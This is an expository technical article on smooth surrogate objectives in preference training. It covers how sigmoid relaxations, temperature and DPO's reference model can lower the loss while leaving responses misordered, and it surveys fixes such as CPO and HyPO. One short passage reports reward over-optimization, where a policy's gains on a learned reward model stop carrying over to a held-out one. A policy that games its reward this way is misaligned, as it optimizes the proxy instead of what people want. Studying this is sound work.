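# Smooth relaxations of discrete objectives in alignment training, and where they diverge from the ranking or constraint intended

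## Discrete goals in alignment training and their smooth replacements

In alignment training, developers adjust an already capable language model so that its responses fit what people want. Many of the goals are discrete, meaning they change in jumps. For example, a model either ranks the better of two responses first or it doesn't, and a response either breaks a safety limit or stays within it. The model's output is also discrete, because it emits one token (a word or part of a word) at a time rather than a blend of several. Gradient descent, the standard training method, needs quantities that change gradually, so developers replace the discrete operation with a smooth function. This replacement is called a relaxation, and the quantity that training then optimizes is called the surrogate objective. Most relaxations have a parameter, the relaxation temperature τ, that sets how smooth they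 are. As τ approaches zero, the relaxation approaches the discrete operation. However, a model can improve on the surrogate objective while the discrete objective stays the same or gets worse.

### How a model learns from preferences

A language model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, given a prompt and the text produced so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model draws the next token from these probabilities and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end (Blondel and Roulet, 2024, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*). In preference training, this model is called the policy. Gradient descent starts from a loss, a number that is lower when the model does better. It computes the gradient, which is how the loss responds to a tiny change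 in each parameter, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the classic recipe into three stages. Developers first train the model on example answers. They then collect preference pairs, each with a prompt, a response people preferred and one they rejected, and fit a reward model to them. In the last stage, the model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 in the last stage.

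A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number per response. Its training rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which gives the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 as

P(1 over 2) = σ(s1 − s2), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here s1 and s2 are the two scores, and σ is the sigmoid, or logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Training minimizes −log σ(s_preferred − s_rejected), averaged over the pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.47 when the preferred response leads by 0.5 and 0.13 when it leads by 2, although the order is right in both cases.

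A policy that simply chased the reward would drift toward whatever text the reward model overrates. Reinforcement learning therefore usually maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the policy, and π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from an earlier stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and a larger β keeps them closer. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and applies the logistic loss to the policy's own log-probabilities, measured against the reference model's and multiplied by β.

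None of these losses measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher probability (for a policy) or the higher score (for a reward model).

### Why a step gives no usable gradient

The simplest way to write the ordering goal is 1[s1 > s2], which equals 1 when response 1 scores higher than response 2 and 0 otherwise. If s1 is 1.5 and s2 is 1.0, the value is 1, and raising s1 by 0.001 does not change it. If the scores are swapped, so that the order is wrong, the value is 0, and raising s1 by 0.001 does not change that either. As Blondel and Roulet explain, the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at the jump. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal to raise s1, however far it is below s2.

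The usual replacement for the step is σ((s1 − s2)/τ). Its derivative with respect to s1 is σ(1 − σ)/τ, with σ evaluated at (s1 − s2)/τ. For a score difference of 0.5, where the step equals 1, the values are as follows.

| τ | Value of the sigmoid | Distance from the step | Gradient at a difference of 0.5 | Gradient at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.438 | 0.123 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0.393 | 0.5 |
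| 0.05 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.0009 | 5 |

As τ falls, the value moves steadily toward the step, but the gradient rises and then falls toward zero. For this difference, the gradient peaks at about 0.45, near τ = 0.32. The same pattern occurs outside alignment in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026), which makes an emulated game console differentiable and includes a sigmoid gate with a sharpness setting that works like 1/τ. At sharpness 2, 6 and 20, the gate's peak gradient is 0.53, 1.00 and 0.15 times the largest value, and it goes to zero in the hard limit.

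A difference of −0.5 gives the same gradients as +0.5, because the sigmoid's slope is symmetric about zero. At τ = 0.05, a pair misordered by this much therefore gets almost no correction. Taking the logarithm, as the reward-model loss does, fixes this. The gradient of −log σ((s1 − s2)/τ) for the same pair is about 20 in magnitude. However, the loss is then unbounded, so a single badly misordered pair can outweigh many that are nearly right.

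The sigmoid can also be read as the probability that response 1 wins a noisy comparison. Blondel and Roulet show that if random noise is added to each score, the probability that response 1 still comes out ahead is a smooth function of the score difference. With Gaussian noise, that function is the Gaussian cumulative curve, with a width set by the noise. Bradley–Terry similarly treats human judgments as noisy reports of an underlying strength. The sigmoid is therefore the target itself if the goal is to predict how often people choose response 1 and Bradley–Terry is right about them, but it only approximates a step function if the goal is to put the better response first. *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles* (2026) shows that comparisons following Bradley–Terry provide a gradient for optimization because their probability varies smoothly with the options, whereas a comparison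 whose probability jumps as soon as one option overtakes the other provides none.

### Four operations and their usual relaxations

Four discrete operations recur in alignment training:

- Ordering responses: a sigmoid of the score difference replaces the test of which score is higher, and soft ranks do the same for longer lists.
- Selecting the best response: softmax weights over all the candidates replace the choice of a single winner.
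- Sampling a token: Gumbel-softmax returns a weighted mixture of tokens in place of one token.
- Enforcing a limit: an average cost or a smooth penalty replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a response broke the limit.

The value of τ can greatly affect selection. Lambert illustrates selection with four responses whose rewards are 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The hard rule selects the first. A softmax over the rewards gives that response 86% of the weight at τ = 0.1 but only 32% at τ = 1, not far above the 25% that equal weighting would give it.

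### Three errors that look alike

When a trained model disappoints, people can blame "the proxy" for at least three different things, and the remedies differ.

The relaxation gap is the difference between the relaxed and the discrete objective for the same model. In the table above, the step function gives the pair a score of 1 and the sigmoid at τ = 2 gives it 0.56, so the gap is 0.44.

Gradient bias is the difference between an estimator's average gradient and the true gradient of the discrete objective. For instance, differentiating through a hard token draw gives an average gradient of zero, even when choosing that token more often would raise the expected reward.

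Reward-model error is the difference between the learned reward and what people want. If a reward model overrates long, confident answers, even an exact maximum over its scores will select the wrong response.

A relaxation gap can be harmless if it shifts every score by a similar amount, but it can also reverse a verdict. *A Differentiable Bayesian Relaxation for Latent Partial-Order Inference* (2026) studies a rule by which one item precedes another only if it leads on every one of d dimensions, so the smallest lead determines the result. The relaxation replaces the hard minimum with a soft one, which is lower by at most τ log d. Suppose an item leads by 0.1 on each of two dimensions. At τ = 0.5 the soft minimum is 0.1 − 0.5 · log 2, or about −0.25, so the item no longer counts as preceding the other, although it does under the original rule. The soft minimum stays positive if τ is below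 0.1/log 2, or about 0.14. The paper concerns inferring orders, not language models, but the bound is also useful for a safety rule that requires several conditions at once, since that rule has the same form.

A step function has no useful gradient, but its average over random choices can be smooth, and gradient bias is measured against the gradient of that average. Suppose a policy chooses between two tokens with rewards 1 and 0, and picks the first with probability p. Its expected reward is p, so the derivative with respect to p is 1. A simulation of one choice draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and outputs the first token if u is below p. With u held fixed, a small change in p almost never alters the output, so every simulated derivative is 0, and their average is 0 instead of 1. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues, 2026)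 gives the general form of this failure, which comes from the jumps in any such sampler.

The gap and the bias can occur separately. A straight-through estimator computes its output with the discrete value, so the output has no relaxation gap. It computes its gradient with a smooth stand-in, and Gourevitch and colleagues note that this gradient is biased by construction, except in special cases such as a reward that is linear in the sampled tokens. With Gumbel-softmax, the gradient is correct for the relaxed objective, and the error comes from the gap between that objective and the discrete one.

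Changing τ does not remove reward-model error. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. Both halves share the same annotators' biases, so this test probably understates the error. Lambert attributes such over-optimization to the "soft" nature of the reward signal, using "soft" to mean learned and imperfect rather than smoothly relaxed.

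### What the temperature trades away

At low τ, the relaxation follows the discrete target closely, but its gradients vanish or vary wildly. Raising τ smooths the gradients but changes the objective being optimized. Both problems appear in small examples.

Suppose model A gives the preferred response a lead of 0.1 in each of two preference pairs, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. Model B leads by 3 in the first pair and trails by 0.5 in the second, so its accuracy is 50%. If the smooth objective divides each lead by τ and sums the sigmoids of the results, model A scores 1.05 at τ = 1 and model B scores 1.33. Training at that temperature would favor model B, because its large lead in the first pair outweighs its mistake in the second. At τ = 0.05, model A scores 1.76 and model B scores 1.00, so the smooth and discrete objectives both favor model A.

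A low τ also causes problems. The gradient nearly vanishes for most pairs but is large for near-ties, so it varies wildly from pair to pair. At τ = 0.05, a tied pair has a gradient of 5, while a pair 0.5 apart has one of 0.0009, more than five thousand times smaller. Suppose the score differences in a dataset are spread evenly between −1 and 1. As τ falls, the average gradient settles near 0.5, while its standard deviation across pairs grows to about 1.2 at τ = 0.05 and about 4 at τ = 0.005. The update then depends on which near-ties happen to be in the batch.

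For token sampling, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, found the same pattern. At small τ the samples are nearly discrete but the gradients have high variance, and at large τ the reverse holds. They usually started training at a high temperature and lowered it to a small value above zero. A decade later, Gourevitch and colleagues still describe the choice in much the same terms. No value of τ is right in general, because its effect depends on its size relative to the score differences it divides. If all scores are multiplied by ten, a τ of 0.5 behaves as 0.05 did before. The same effect can arise during training if the model's scores spread apart.

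### τ, β and sampling temperature

Three different settings are called temperature in this literature. The relaxation temperature τ is used only in training and changes what kind of object an operation returns. At a high τ, Gumbel-softmax might return a mixture of 60% of one token and 40% of another, rather than a single token, but users would never see this mixture.

Sampling temperature divides the logits before the softmax during text generation. This changes how often the model draws each token, but each draw is still one whole token. With two tokens whose logits are 2 and 1, the model picks the first 73% of the time at a sampling temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range when developers generate many responses to keep the best. Lowering the sampling temperature does not narrow a relaxation gap from training.

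The preference-loss scale β is harder to distinguish from the temperature τ because it appears in two places with opposite effects. In DPO's loss, β multiplies a difference of log-probability ratios, so a large β steepens the sigmoid, as a small τ would. In the reinforcement-learning objective, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Here β divides the reward, so a small β concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring responses. Raising β to sharpen DPO's sigmoid therefore also changes how strongly the objective holds the policy to the reference model.

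The notation is also inconsistent. *Learning with Algorithmic Supervision via Continuous Relaxations* (2021) uses β for the inverse of the relaxation temperature, so its β = 20 corresponds to τ = 0.05. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024) calls τ a temperature, but a larger τ makes the sigmoid steeper, which brings it closer to a step function and makes it harder to optimize.

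## Preference pairs: how the loss can fall while the order stays wrong

Open models trained with DPO often give the preferred response the higher probability in little more than half of preference pairs, even though DPO trains directly on such pairs. This is partly because DPO's loss measures how the policy has moved relative to the reference model, whereas the order of two responses depends on the policy alone. Training also minimizes the average loss over pairs, so a large lead in one pair can offset a mistake in another.

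### Where DPO's margin comes from

The derivation starts from the optimal policy for the reinforcement-learning objective,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. However, the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses share the same Z(x), so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO in 2023, then put the policy being trained in place of π*. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, leaving out the prompt, this gives the margin

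m = β [log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l))],

and the loss for the pair is −log σ(m). The first logarithm is the policy log ratio, which is above zero exactly when the policy orders the pair correctly. The second is the reference log ratio, which stays fixed throughout training.

If the reference gives both responses the same probability, m has the same sign as the policy log ratio, and the loss is a smooth substitute for counting misordered pairs. Divided by log 2, the loss for a pair equals 1 at a tie, exceeds 1 whenever the pair is misordered, and falls gradually toward 0 as the policy makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other.

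With any other reference, the loss is a surrogate for a different count. The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward for a response, and m is positive when the preferred response has the larger implicit reward. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that m therefore compares policy-to-reference ratios, not the policy's own probabilities. Training logs can obscure this difference. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, logs the share of pairs with a positive m as "dpo_pair_accuracy". A reading of 90% means that on 90% of pairs the policy has raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the reference, but the policy could still give the preferred response the lower probability on most of those pairs.

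### When the reference starts out wrong

In an example with β = 0.1, the reference log ratio is −3, so the reference model gives the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the preferred one. Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.693. If the policy log ratio then rises to −1, m becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to 0.598, but the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. The order becomes correct only when the policy log ratio passes zero, which requires a loss below 0.554.

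If the reference log ratio is −30, the starting loss is again 0.693, but correcting the order requires a loss below 0.049. A policy that raises the log ratio to −10 reduces the loss by more than 80%, to 0.127, but still gives the rejected response about 22,000 times the probability of the preferred one.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) proves that the policy orders a pair correctly if and only if the loss is at most −log σ(−β × reference log ratio). This threshold differs from pair to pair, so the average loss does not show how many pairs are in the right order. The loss can also rise while the order stays right. If the reference log ratio is +3 and the policy log ratio falls to +1, the loss is 0.798, higher than at the start.

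The gradient for such a pair always points toward the right order, but it weakens too early. Its size is proportional to σ(−m), which is 0.5 at the start of training and shrinks as the policy improves on the reference. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this "premature satisfaction". In their example β is 1, the reference log ratio is −3 and the policy log ratio is −1, so σ(−m) has already dropped to 0.119. With β = 0.1 and a reference log ratio of −30, σ(−m) is down to 0.052, about a tenth of its starting value, when the policy log ratio reaches −1, just short of the right order. Unlimited training on that pair alone would still correct the order. In practice the same parameters must also fit thousands of other pairs, and developers often stop after a single pass through the data.

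Changing the loss function does not necessarily correct the order. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, which is lowest when the policy's log ratio of preferred to rejected response probability exceeds the reference model's by a fixed amount. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model favors the rejected response by more than that amount, the policy still ranks the rejected response higher even when the IPO loss is zero.

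### When one pair pays for another

Suppose the reference is neutral and there are two pairs. An even policy has a margin of 0.1 on each, so it orders both correctly, and its average loss is 0.644. A lopsided policy has margins of 3 and −0.1, with losses of 0.049 and 0.744, which average 0.396. Minimizing the loss therefore favors the lopsided policy, although its ranking accuracy is 50% and the even policy's is 100%. Raising the first pair's margin from 0.1 to 3 lowers its loss by 0.596, while reducing the second pair's margin from 0.1 to −0.1 raises its loss by only 0.100.

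A sum of plain sigmoids also lets a large margin on one pair offset a wrong order on another, as in the two-model example of the previous section. The logarithm in DPO's loss limits this, and the lopsided policy no longer has the lower loss once it trails by about 0.9 on the second pair. But small mistakes still add little to the loss, and large margins are easy to reach. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 corresponds to a log ratio of 30, which is not unusual for responses of a few hundred tokens.

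Removing the reference model would not prevent this trade, because it comes from averaging the loss over pairs. The trade matters when a policy cannot satisfy all its pairs at once, and its effect then also depends on the mix of comparisons in the dataset. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a three-response example in which uneven comparison counts lead DPO to rank the best response last. The next section covers the conditions that rule this out.

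### What Chen and colleagues measured in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested open models on six preference datasets, using 1,000 random examples from each. They scored each response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This lowers the scores of long responses, and preferred responses are usually longer, so they also computed a length-normalized accuracy using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The preference-tuned models, among them Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO, had accuracies below 60% on most of the datasets. The clear exception was a synthetic dataset, on which Zephyr reached 95% with length normalization.

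Low accuracy alone does not show that training failed, since the objective itself may not call for the right order. To separate the two, the researchers worked out the best achievable policy. If a share α of people prefer y_w, and Bradley–Terry holds, perfect optimization of either DPO or the reinforcement-learning objective gives

policy log ratio = reference log ratio + (1/β) · log[α/(1 − α)].

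This formula requires several votes per pair, so they used the AlpacaFarm validation set, where four people had judged each pair. They did not know β for every model, so they tried values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median of the resulting ideal accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Ideal accuracy | Length-normalized accuracy | Ideal, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
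| Tulu 2 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points, but there is reason for some caution about the ideal values. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote (which the researchers counted as α = 0.999) adds only about 0.7 to the log ratio. Log ratios between full responses are often in the tens, so the ideal policy at that β should keep most of the reference model's mistakes. Yet the lowest ideal accuracy reported for Zephyr without length normalization, over the whole range of β, is 90%.

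Comparing models before and after preference training avoids this problem. On the same AlpacaFarm pairs, DPO barely changed ranking accuracy. Tulu 2 7B went from 41.9% to 42.1%, and Zephyr from 41.5% to 42.1%. With length normalization, Tulu rose from 53.2% to 53.4% and Zephyr fell from 54.5% to 54.3%.

Chen and colleagues then ran DPO on GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, with three random seeds each, using Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses. During training, they sorted the training pairs by whether the reference model and the current policy ordered them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs by the time the validation loss reached its lowest point. The loss had fallen mostly because margins grew on pairs already in the right order. Accuracy improved substantially only long after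 the model had begun to overfit. Poor generalization cannot explain the uncorrected pairs, because they were in the training set.

### Measurements on newer models

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 training examples with preferences labeled by GPT-4, and found a ranking accuracy of 55.9% on the evaluation set. Even a stronger reference model, already aligned with another preference method, misordered about 45% of the training pairs. A better reference model therefore leaves DPO with fewer misordered pairs to correct, but still with many.

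*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of the DPO-trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B. This reward picks the right response in 55.4% of pairs, against 68.0% for the best dedicated reward model of the same size listed beside it. When the task is to find the best of several candidates, the figures are 31.1% and 46.6%. A DPO policy can thus rank responses poorly even when the comparison accounts for the reference model, as the training loss does.

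Preference accuracy can depend on whether responses are ranked by implicit reward or by probability. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that, after DPO, the two rankings agree on only about half of pairs, so a before-and-after comparison that switches from one to the other is hard to interpret. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for producing video advertisements, reports that DPO raised preference accuracy from 50.2% to 57.4%. The first figure comes from ranking responses by their probability under the model before DPO, and the second from ranking them by implicit reward, so some or all of the increase could come from the change of measure.

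### A target that can lie below zero

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, connect DPO to an older method for learning rankings. A margin ranking loss, or hinge loss, has the form max(0, target − lead). It penalizes a pair until the preferred item leads by the target amount and is zero after that. For fixed log ratios, they show that as β grows, DPO's loss divided by β approaches

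max(0, reference log ratio − policy log ratio).

DPO is thus a soft hinge loss whose target is the reference model's log ratio. A designer of a ranking system would set the target at zero or above. But if the reference log ratio is −3, DPO's target is also −3, and a policy with a log ratio of −2 meets it while still giving the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one.

The paper also argues, less convincingly, that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the best RLHF policy orders every pair correctly. The proof finds a policy with a lower DPO loss than the RLHF optimum by moving a little more probability to y_w. But the same step works for any pair that always carries the same label, whether or not the RLHF optimum orders every pair correctly. If the labels vary in the proportions Bradley–Terry predicts, the formula of Chen and colleagues gives both methods the same optimum,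 even for pairs that the optimum orders incorrectly. The paper's argument about the target does not depend on the equivalence claim.

Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens with Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1 on an UltraFeedback-based dataset. In 45.5% of pairs, the reference model favored the worse response by more than the reward could correct. The reference log ratios had a standard deviation of 46.69, while the correction from the reward averaged only 0.20. That average is probably smaller than real preferences would produce. It corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which under Bradley–Terry means that people choose the better response 50.5% of the time. If they chose it 75% of the time, the correction would be about 11. Assuming normally distributed log ratios, that would still be too small in roughly 37% of pairs.

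#### Raising the target

Yang and colleagues' remedy is Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). It adds to the RLHF objective a bonus, weighted by γ, for the average policy log ratio over the preference data. After an approximation, the loss becomes −log σ(m − g), with

g = γ [1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)].

Subtracting g raises the target, and a large enough γ lifts the target above zero for every pair. But g can be very large for long text. At γ = 0.25, a response with a log-probability of −100 contributes more than 10^42 to g, which would keep the gradient weight at 1 no matter what the policy did. To act as a moderate margin, g must be computed from per-token probabilities or rescaled in some other way.

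In experiments on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CPO's gains over DPO were small on AlpacaEval 2 and clearer on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks use a language model as judge and report how often it prefers the tested model's answer to a baseline's. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO won 25.15% of comparisons and DPO 24.60%, or 26.57% and 25.09% after correcting for length. On Arena-Hard, which uses more difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6% and DPO 28.9%, and the 90% confidence intervals are separated by a narrow gap.

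A test with deliberately damaged reference models gives more direct evidence of the mechanism. The researchers fine-tuned the model on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then ran DPO and CPO on the rest. When 20% of the data was used for the damage, the length-corrected win rate was 27.60% for CPO and 17.23% for DPO. At 40%, the rates were 24.34% and 15.98%. The researchers also tracked the share of pairs on which the policy had improved on the reference but still had the wrong order. This share rose from zero early in training under both methods. It then dropped quickly under CPO, while many pairs stayed in the wrong order under DPO.

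#### Clipping the reference

Yuan and colleagues' method, HyPO, makes a single, simpler change to DPO, replacing the reference log ratio with zero whenever it is negative. For the pair with a reference log ratio of −3 and a policy log ratio of −1, the margin at β = 0.1 changes from 0.2 to −0.1, so the loss stays above 0.693 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. In a run with otherwise identical settings, this raised ranking accuracy from 55.9% to 60.4%, which still left about four pairs in ten in the wrong order. The judge preferred HyPO's answers to DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons.

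HyPO's main result is a 41.2% average relative improvement over DPO on the benchmarks, but that version combines clipping with a stronger reference model and an extra fixed margin. In the Llama-3 ablations, the full method beats DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points. Without the two additions, the advantage is 4.7 points, so clipping accounts for about half of the gain.

Yang and colleagues also propose a second loss, E-CPOC, which needs no reward model and has stronger guarantees, but they did not test it. It has the same target as the smoothed version of HyPO, a soft maximum of the reference log ratio and a chosen threshold, though the two papers write it differently. HyPO's results are therefore the closest available to an experimental test of E-CPOC, and they are encouraging. However, Yang and colleagues also compared CPO with a version of DPO that clips the reference at zero, which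 is E-CPOC's limiting case with no smoothing and a threshold of zero. The clipped version reached a length-corrected win rate of 23.86%, compared with 33.97% for CPO. They give no figure for plain DPO under the same judge, so the two papers do not contradict each other. CPO's result also depends on tuning, falling from 32.56% at γ = 0.20 to 26.32% at γ = 0.15.

Another way to restore the intended order is to use it as a switch. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) adds a penalty to DPO that is active only while the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability. The switch is an exact step function, but its zero gradient is not a problem because the method blocks gradients through it and uses it only to decide where the penalty applies. The penalty acts on the response the reference model would produce by always choosing its most likely token.

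### What changing β repairs

Raising β steepens DPO's sigmoid, which can make the loss agree with a count of misordered pairs about which of the two policies is better. If both policies' log ratios stay fixed, multiplying β by 10 changes the even policy's margins to 1 and 1, with a loss of 0.313, and the lopsided policy's to 30 and −1, with a loss of 0.657. The loss now favors the even policy, as it does for any factor above about 4.8. This change may not last, because it disappears if the policy's log ratios shrink by the same factor.

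A higher β does not correct for a reference model that ranks the pair wrongly. Because β multiplies the policy and reference log ratios alike, raising it makes the step sharper but leaves it in the wrong place. The table shows the pair with a reference log ratio of −3 when the policy's log ratio has reached −1. The last column applies the formula for the ideal policy, assuming 75% of people prefer y_w.

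| β | Loss | Loss needed for the right order | Gradient weight, relative to the start | Ideal log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.664 | 0.649 | 97% | 33.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.598 | 0.554 | 90% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.049 | 24% | −1.9 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.0000003 | 0.01% | −2.8 |

At β = 1, the loss is very low, but the order is wrong. Perfect optimization would not correct the order, because the ideal log ratio is negative.

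Lowering β helps with this pair. The gradient keeps nearly its full weight, and the ideal policy ranks the pair correctly when β is below log[α/(1 − α)] divided by the size of the reference model's deficit. With 75% agreement (α = 0.75), the limit is about 0.37 for a deficit of 3 and 0.037 for a deficit of 30. Yuan and colleagues tried 0.01 and 0.1 for standard DPO, so values in common use are low enough for many pairs.

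The drawback is that a low β weakens the pull toward the reference model, and the ideal policy may be very far from it. At β = 0.03, the log ratio in the table would have to rise from −3 to 33.6. Chen and colleagues found that real training stops well short of the theoretical optimum, so a better optimum may make little practical difference. A low β also makes it easier for a larger margin on one pair to offset a wrong order on another. Near m = 0, the loss is approximately linear, log 2 − m/2. When β is small enough to keep every margin in that region, the average loss depends only on the total of the margins, not on how many pairs are in the right order.

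No single β therefore fixes both failures. Clipping or raising the target deals with a wrong reference directly and leaves β free to control the steepness and the distance from the reference model.

### Whether ranking accuracy is the right test

Ranking accuracy tests a language model on responses that somebody else has already written, although the model's job is to write its own. Chen and colleagues do not recommend it as a measure of quality. Two of them, Zhang and Ranganath (2025), later made a more detailed case against it in *Preference learning made easy*, arguing that an evaluation should weight each response by how often the model would produce it. Ranking accuracy instead weights responses by how often they appear in a dataset, and the model might almost never write them. Zhang and Ranganath favor the win rate, the chance that people prefer the model's response to a competitor's.

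Suppose a policy starts with a probability of 2% for the preferred response and 1% for the rejected one, and training lowers these to 0.2% and 0.01%. The preferred response is now 20 times as likely as the rejected one instead of twice. With the starting policy as the reference and β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.585, and the order is right throughout. But the policy gives 99.8% of its probability to other responses, and neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy measures whether those are any good. Several groups have observed that DPO can lower the probability of both responses.

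A wrong order can also be harmless. Chen and colleagues list the training pairs that are hardest to correct. In the first, a user says they will check a website to see whether a VPN service is trustworthy. The preferred response is a long paragraph of advice about choosing a VPN, and the rejected one is "You're welcome." The reference log ratio is −457.6, mostly because any particular long paragraph is far less likely than a stock phrase. At β = 0.1, correcting the order would require a loss of about 10^−20. A developer would have no good reason to want that, since a policy could give good advice here without making this exact paragraph more likely than a two-word reply.

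*FocalPO* (2025) responds to Chen and colleagues' finding by giving misordered pairs less weight and concentrating on pairs that the model already orders correctly, whereas HyPO strengthens the gradient on misordered pairs. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, FocalPO had a higher length-corrected win rate than DPO in all four settings, for example 27.2% against 24.3% on the Llama-3-8B base model. HyPO scored higher still, but its full version had the two additions. Both approaches improved on DPO, which is further reason to treat a higher win rate as weak evidence that a method has repaired the ranking. The same caution applies to CPO's benchmark results.

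*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) notes that UltraFeedback's labels agree with human judgments only 59% to 68% of the time, partly because many pairs are near-ties. Even a policy with perfect ranking accuracy on such data would reproduce the labeling errors. In that study, removing pairs whose labels disagreed with an independent reward model improved DPO-trained models on almost all benchmarks. Methods that push harder on misordered pairs are more exposed to bad labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error more than DPO would when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

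Ranking accuracy is still useful for checking whether training has changed the order as intended, provided the labels are reliable and the responses are similar in length. It matters most when developers use a policy's own probabilities to choose among candidate responses, because a misordered pair then leads directly to the wrong choice.

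## When minimizing a smooth preference loss guarantees the right ranking

A surrogate loss is consistent if minimizing it also minimizes the ranking error, which is the share of comparisons that the model's scores put in the wrong order. The logistic loss used for reward models and DPO is consistent for a single pair of responses, provided the model can assign any scores. Consistency can fail when one set of scores has to fit several noisy comparisons, or when the model can represent only some scoring functions. For DPO, the score is the implicit reward, so consistency does not guarantee that the policy's own probabilities are in the right order.

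### A single pair of responses

Suppose 60% of people prefer response 1 to response 2, and the model scores response 1 higher by d. The average logistic loss is

0.6 · log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.4 · log(1 + e^d),

which is lowest at d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Since d is positive, the order is right, and the same holds for any majority. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2012), in *The asymptotics of ranking algorithms*, recount the general rule from the theory of classification. A convex loss on the score difference is consistent for one pair exactly when it has a well-defined, downward slope at zero.

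Getting close to the minimum is also enough, but how close depends on the size of the majority. In the example, the lowest loss is 0.673 and a tie gives 0.693, so any model whose loss is less than 0.020 above the minimum orders the pair correctly. If only 51% prefer response 1, a tie is just 0.0002 above the minimum. In general, if the loss exceeds the minimum by ε, the excess ranking error is at most √(2ε). *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a further bound on the error in the policy, of order ε^(1/4), so halving that bound requires reducing the excess loss by a factor of 16.

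### Several responses and noisy preferences

With three or more responses, one score per response has to fit all the comparisons. Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, showed that consistency can then fail even with unlimited data and a model that can assign any scores. One of their constructions has three responses:

- 25% of comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and people always choose 1.
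- 1% are between responses 2 and 3, and people always choose 2.
- 74% are between responses 1 and 3. Response 1 wins 50 of every 74, and response 3 wins the other 24.

The best order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts only the 24% of comparisons that response 3 won. But the logistic loss is lowest when response 1 scores 3.26 above response 2 and 0.79 above response 3, which ranks response 3 above response 2. This happens because response 2 lost every comparison with response 1, while response 3 lost only about two-thirds of its comparisons with response 1, and comparisons between responses 2 and 3 are too rare to offset that difference.

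The mistake affects only 1% of comparisons, but more data will not remove it. Duchi and colleagues prove that every convex loss on score differences fails in some case like this, even when the majority preferences contain no cycles and reinforce one another. Adding margins that grow with preference strength does not help.

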